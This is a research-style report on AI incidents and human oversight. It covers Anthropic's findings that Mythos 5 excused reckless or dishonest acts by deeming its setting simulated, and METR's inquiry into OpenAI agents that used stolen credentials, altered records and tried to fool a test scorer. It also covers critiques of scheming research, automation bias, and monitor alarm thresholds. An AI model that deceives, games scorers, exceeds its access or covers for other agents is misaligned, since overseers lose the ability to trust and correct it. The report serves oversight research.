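There is also a good case that the models' reasoning was biased, based on several kinds of evidence from two organisations. Acknowledgements fell as the evidence grew, which is especially hard to explain otherwise. The main objection is that Claude models spend much of their training in simulations, so their strong expectation of being in one comes partly from experience. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program was simulated, which it was. This may explain where the habit came from, but the habit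 is just as unsafe on the real internet.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but its training decisions seem to have made matters worse. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second, which its employees found more usable, and now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while a version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8.

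Nobody has established that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth. The evidence that it did is the 44 descriptions, the slight rise in words of doubt and the private notes, and each has an innocent explanation. A model that had sincerely deceived itself would behave in nearly all the ways the experiments recorded. One commenter on the July report pointed out that interpretability tools might correctly show that such a model represented the internet as simulated, yet the model would be no less misaligned.

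Anthropic also found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The misalignment was in the means the models used. The July reading is still partly right, because the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline. The mistake was to treat the faulty set-up as a reason to clear the models of blame.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether newer Claude models have improved or have become better at recognising tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model said, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models also did much better in the institute's simulations, but they suspected a test of alignment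 far more often than Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic lists other limits. Small changes in a question's wording altered the answers, and edited transcripts never quite reproduce the original conditions. A rerun also starts from what the model had already done, which may encourage it to keep acting the same way. Language models graded most of the results, and people could check only some of the grades, so the company trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

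Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it, and has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on the Claude incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed other claims by Anthropic, but it was based only on the company's internal risk report, without the access promised for the investigation.

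## How human overseers misread outputs, and procedures that help

Anthropic's first reading of the Claude incidents was too lenient. Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and see plans or abilities that aren't there. People who study animal minds have made both mistakes, and some AI researchers now try to learn from their experience.

### Signing apes and scheming models

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many researchers took such combinations as evidence that apes could use language. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same with his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted what happened in them, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.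 One famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating the mistakes of ape language research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and want better evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

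One of their complaints is that the field relies on anecdotes. In a well-known example, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be blind. People who retell this often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do.

Missing controls are another problem. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the experimenters' definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. That definition would also include Deep Blue's random rook move in 1997.

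They also think the field lacks a theory of what would count as scheming. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert but also said another was better, nobody would worry if it wavered between the two. They argue that many alarming experiments have the same structure, with a shutdown or a blackmail opportunity in place of the dessert. As with the shutdown tests, a model's response to conflicting instructions is a poor basis for inferring a survival drive, but it still matters if the model disables a safeguard to resolve the conflict.

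The Gardners raised the chimpanzee Washoe like a child, which may have inclined them to see language in her signing. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers who fear rogue AI are similarly inclined to find evidence of it. That is plausible, but a company that investigates its own product has an incentive not to find such evidence.

A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with much of this, but replied that whether a study needs controls depends on its aim. To estimate how often a model misbehaves, you need controls, because it is easy to make a model misbehave by telling it to. If you are searching for failures, one real instance can be enough, since it refutes a claim such as "this model always follows its rules". The TaskRabbit story shows that GPT-4 could lie to a person, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 would look for someone to deceive.

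The two sides also disagree about words like "pretend" and "want". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, and we learn little from the performance about how the actor behaves offstage. The researcher answered that the comparison supports using these words, because they describe the character, which is what users deal with. This seems right for an agent, because the files it deletes are real whether or not it is playing a character. But the character may change with the prompt, so the words shouldn't suggest a lasting aim that nobody has tested for.

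### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model did something in a particular setting, at a particular rate, according to a particular judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use. Causal evidence identifies what produces the behaviour, such as a training signal or a phrase in the prompt. If an agent deletes logs in 12 of 50 tests, that count is behavioural evidence. Showing that engineers then miss a real intrusion would be functional evidence, and showing that the deletions stop when logging no longer slows the agent would be causal evidence.

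A study doesn't have to reach all three levels. A behavioural result can justify closer monitoring, but a claim about what the model intended needs causal evidence.

Even a behavioural result can depend heavily on how it is scored. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually have another language model score the answers, and count those beyond some threshold as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

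Those answers came from later experiments. A researcher who managed the original study defended its judge. He had read roughly 500 answers that it labelled misaligned, and his team had added a second judge for coherence and tried other thresholds. He thought more judges and human graders would have delayed the paper for almost no benefit, and he worried about "performative" science, in which people add checks only because reviewers expect them. Another researcher replied that a slightly different judge prompt had once shifted the rates in a project so much that the project's team spent days looking for a bug in its code. The first researcher then agreed that more detail would have helped later work.

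A threefold range matters little for a claim that a large effect exists, but it is too wide to support a claim that some treatment lowers the rate by two points. Even the claim that an effect exists needs a comparison. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.88 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

High agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right, because they can agree even when a question can't be answered from the information they have. DeceptionBench, a test of deception in language models, reported 97.1 percent agreement with human graders. But Gupta and colleagues read its scenarios and found that 18 percent lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

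### Failing to see what is there

Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. Experimenters put a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the treat somewhere new and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs searched badly. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that the container had distracted the dogs, and that dogs did better on other tests.

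Language models often get sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999 wrong, partly because of how the digits are formatted. A model reads digits in chunks, and the usual chunking makes the columns hard to line up. Grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve its answers, so an overseer who concluded from the errors that the model couldn't add would underestimate it.

People also overlook things because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists missed it. An overseer searching a transcript for lies could likewise miss an agent openly switching off backups.

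### How professionals use a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

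| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the help readers got from right advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, separates the two by comparing people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. Based on these figures, the advice helps on average if it is right more than about 26 percent of the time, or 42 percent for students. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is rarely true.

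Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice, but how much is unclear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. But Dratsch's most experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong advice, so experience doesn't protect people reliably. Nobody has much experience with an output that lacks a precedent, either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people also defer more when an output is harder to check, and the AI's explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

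Overseers may judge a case correctly but still act on an AI's wrong output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases that the trainees had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A company that recorded its overseers' assessments but not their actions would miss this.

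The opposite error is common too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. They counted a diagnosis as accurate if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

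The radiologists performed better on average when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own although both came partly from the same image. Suppose pneumonia starts at even odds and a faint shadow multiplies the odds by four. If the radiologist and the AI both rely on that shadow, the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent. This double counting could make the AI's advice harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit of its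 advice. With these errors uncorrected, the best arrangement sent most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Radiologists in Agarwal's study relied on the AI too little, while those in Dratsch's relied on it too much. These results are compatible, since someone can give a machine's advice too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Telling overseers to trust AI less would therefore reduce over-reliance but worsen under-reliance. They need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong and whether it is using the same evidence as they are.

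### Where to set the alarm

A company with thousands of agents can't have people read every output, so it uses monitors that score how suspicious each output is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Signal detection theory* describes how well this works. A *hit* is an alarm about a concerning output, and a *false alarm* is an alarm about an ordinary one. Lowering the threshold produces more of both.

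If p is the share of outputs that are concerning, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is concerning, and a monitor flags 95 percent of concerning outputs and 1 percent of the rest. Among a million outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 concerning ones and raise 9,999 false alarms about the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or about 0.9 percent, would be correct.

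The company can raise the threshold. If the scores for ordinary and concerning outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the same monitor would give these results per million outputs:

| False-alarm rate | Concerning outputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37% |

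The best row depends on the cost of reviewing an alarm and the cost of missing a concerning output. If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $100,000, the first row is cheapest, at about $200,000 for reviews and $500,000 for misses. Misses alone cost $1.9 million in the second row. So a monitor can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. If a miss costs only $2,000, however, the second row is cheapest.

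This assumes that people keep reading the alarms carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one agent request after another stop paying attention to them. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the real alarms in the first row, they would catch about 48 concerning outputs, fewer than alert reviewers would catch with the strictest threshold.

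The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are also less certain than they look. Developers measure the hit rate on known kinds of misconduct, and it may be much lower for something new. The false-alarm rate can change with the material. When Gupta and colleagues tested published deception probes on honest text that sounded deceptive, such as sarcasm or an actor's lines, the false-alarm rate reached 87 to 100 percent in several settings. A company therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own agents' ordinary work and examine a random sample of outputs that raised no alarm.

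### Procedures for checking a reading

Before running a test, overseers can write down what each interpretation of an output predicts. Someone who thinks an agent switched off logging for speed would predict that it will leave logging on when logging doesn't slow it down. If the agent switches it off anyway, the written prediction makes it harder to invent a reason why the speed theory still holds. Agarwal and colleagues registered their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason. Strange outputs often suggest explanations that nobody had listed. Overseers should still pursue these, but test them on new runs rather than on the transcript that suggested them.

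In blind labelling, the people who classify outputs don't know which answer would support the theory. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been responding to the questioner's unconscious movements. A second person could remove the model's name and the test condition from AI transcripts before anyone grades them. Graders who didn't know whether the target was real could also have listed Mythos 5's invalid arguments more fairly.

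There is little direct evidence of how much either practice improves judgements about AI. The case for them comes mainly from other sciences, and both require few resources.

Reading transcripts by hand has a better record. It exposed the missing facts in DeceptionBench and the scoring faults in the two-by-two study of threats to a model and harm to the world. But it is too slow to cover everything, so overseers should read a random sample as well as the cases a monitor picked out. Otherwise they will learn only about the kinds of output the monitor can already recognise.

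Rival teams help catch misreadings because they hope for different results. In the dispute over Palisade's shutdown tests, each side had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's interpretation, and readers could compare the experiments.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The largest outside investigation so far concerned the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

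Nobody could read all the material in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages. These agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. A second analysis agent defended the omission, partly because other agents had approved the act.

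GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack itself, making up about 5 percent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. A model from another company would have been a more independent check.

Automated searches of the transcripts produced both false alarms and misses. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. An earlier search for deception missed that agents had altered some of the records.

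The investigators marked what they didn't understand. They put paraphrases of the agents' reasoning in curly braces and added angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have suggested that they understood it better than they did. This is a good habit for any report on strange outputs, since a smooth paraphrase hides the writer's guesses.

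The investigators changed their conclusions after seeing more data. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they randomly sampled the agents' messages and looked for the transcripts containing them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simple search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them.

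With the fuller set, they could reconstruct large joint projects that they had been unsure about. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of those projects, was an agent's name. Early reports had said that the agents broke in to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

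The inquiry covered only seven agreed questions, and almost all of the evidence came from one week. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 of computing credits for the analysis, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important beyond what the report noted. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting decisions. Critics objected that investigators aren't fully independent if the company can edit their report and refuse them the next visit. That is a fair objection to the terms, although the only alternative would have been the company's own account.

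The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed a broader approach a month earlier, in which companies would log such incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would work. The August inquiry excluded all three questions. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a short first inquiry makes sense if a longer one follows.

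### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene or override the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

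These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Nobody can promise to interpret an output without precedent correctly, as the commentators on AlphaGo's Move 37 found. But the oversight duty in Article 14 is proportional to the risk, and an overseer can reject an output without understanding it. If a system ranks an unusual applicant last for no visible reason, the recruiter can ignore the ranking and read the application.

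The recruiter must first notice that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the power to act. Without both, overseers can end up responsible for harm they had no real chance to prevent. The understanding they need may be hard to get when a recruitment system is built on another company's language model. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), the firm that sells such a system may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and the employer who uses it then struggles to oversee it.

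Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or combine their judgement with the system's so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The radiology results suggest that the third is difficult even for familiar images. For unprecedented outputs, taking over is the most realistic, provided that the work can safely pause or a person can do it. Pausing is easier in recruitment, where an application can wait until tomorrow, than on an electricity grid, where the overseer may have only seconds.

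Taking over also requires skills that fade when a machine does all the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues think it applies to AI agents. A company that depends on people to step in therefore has to keep giving them some of the work.
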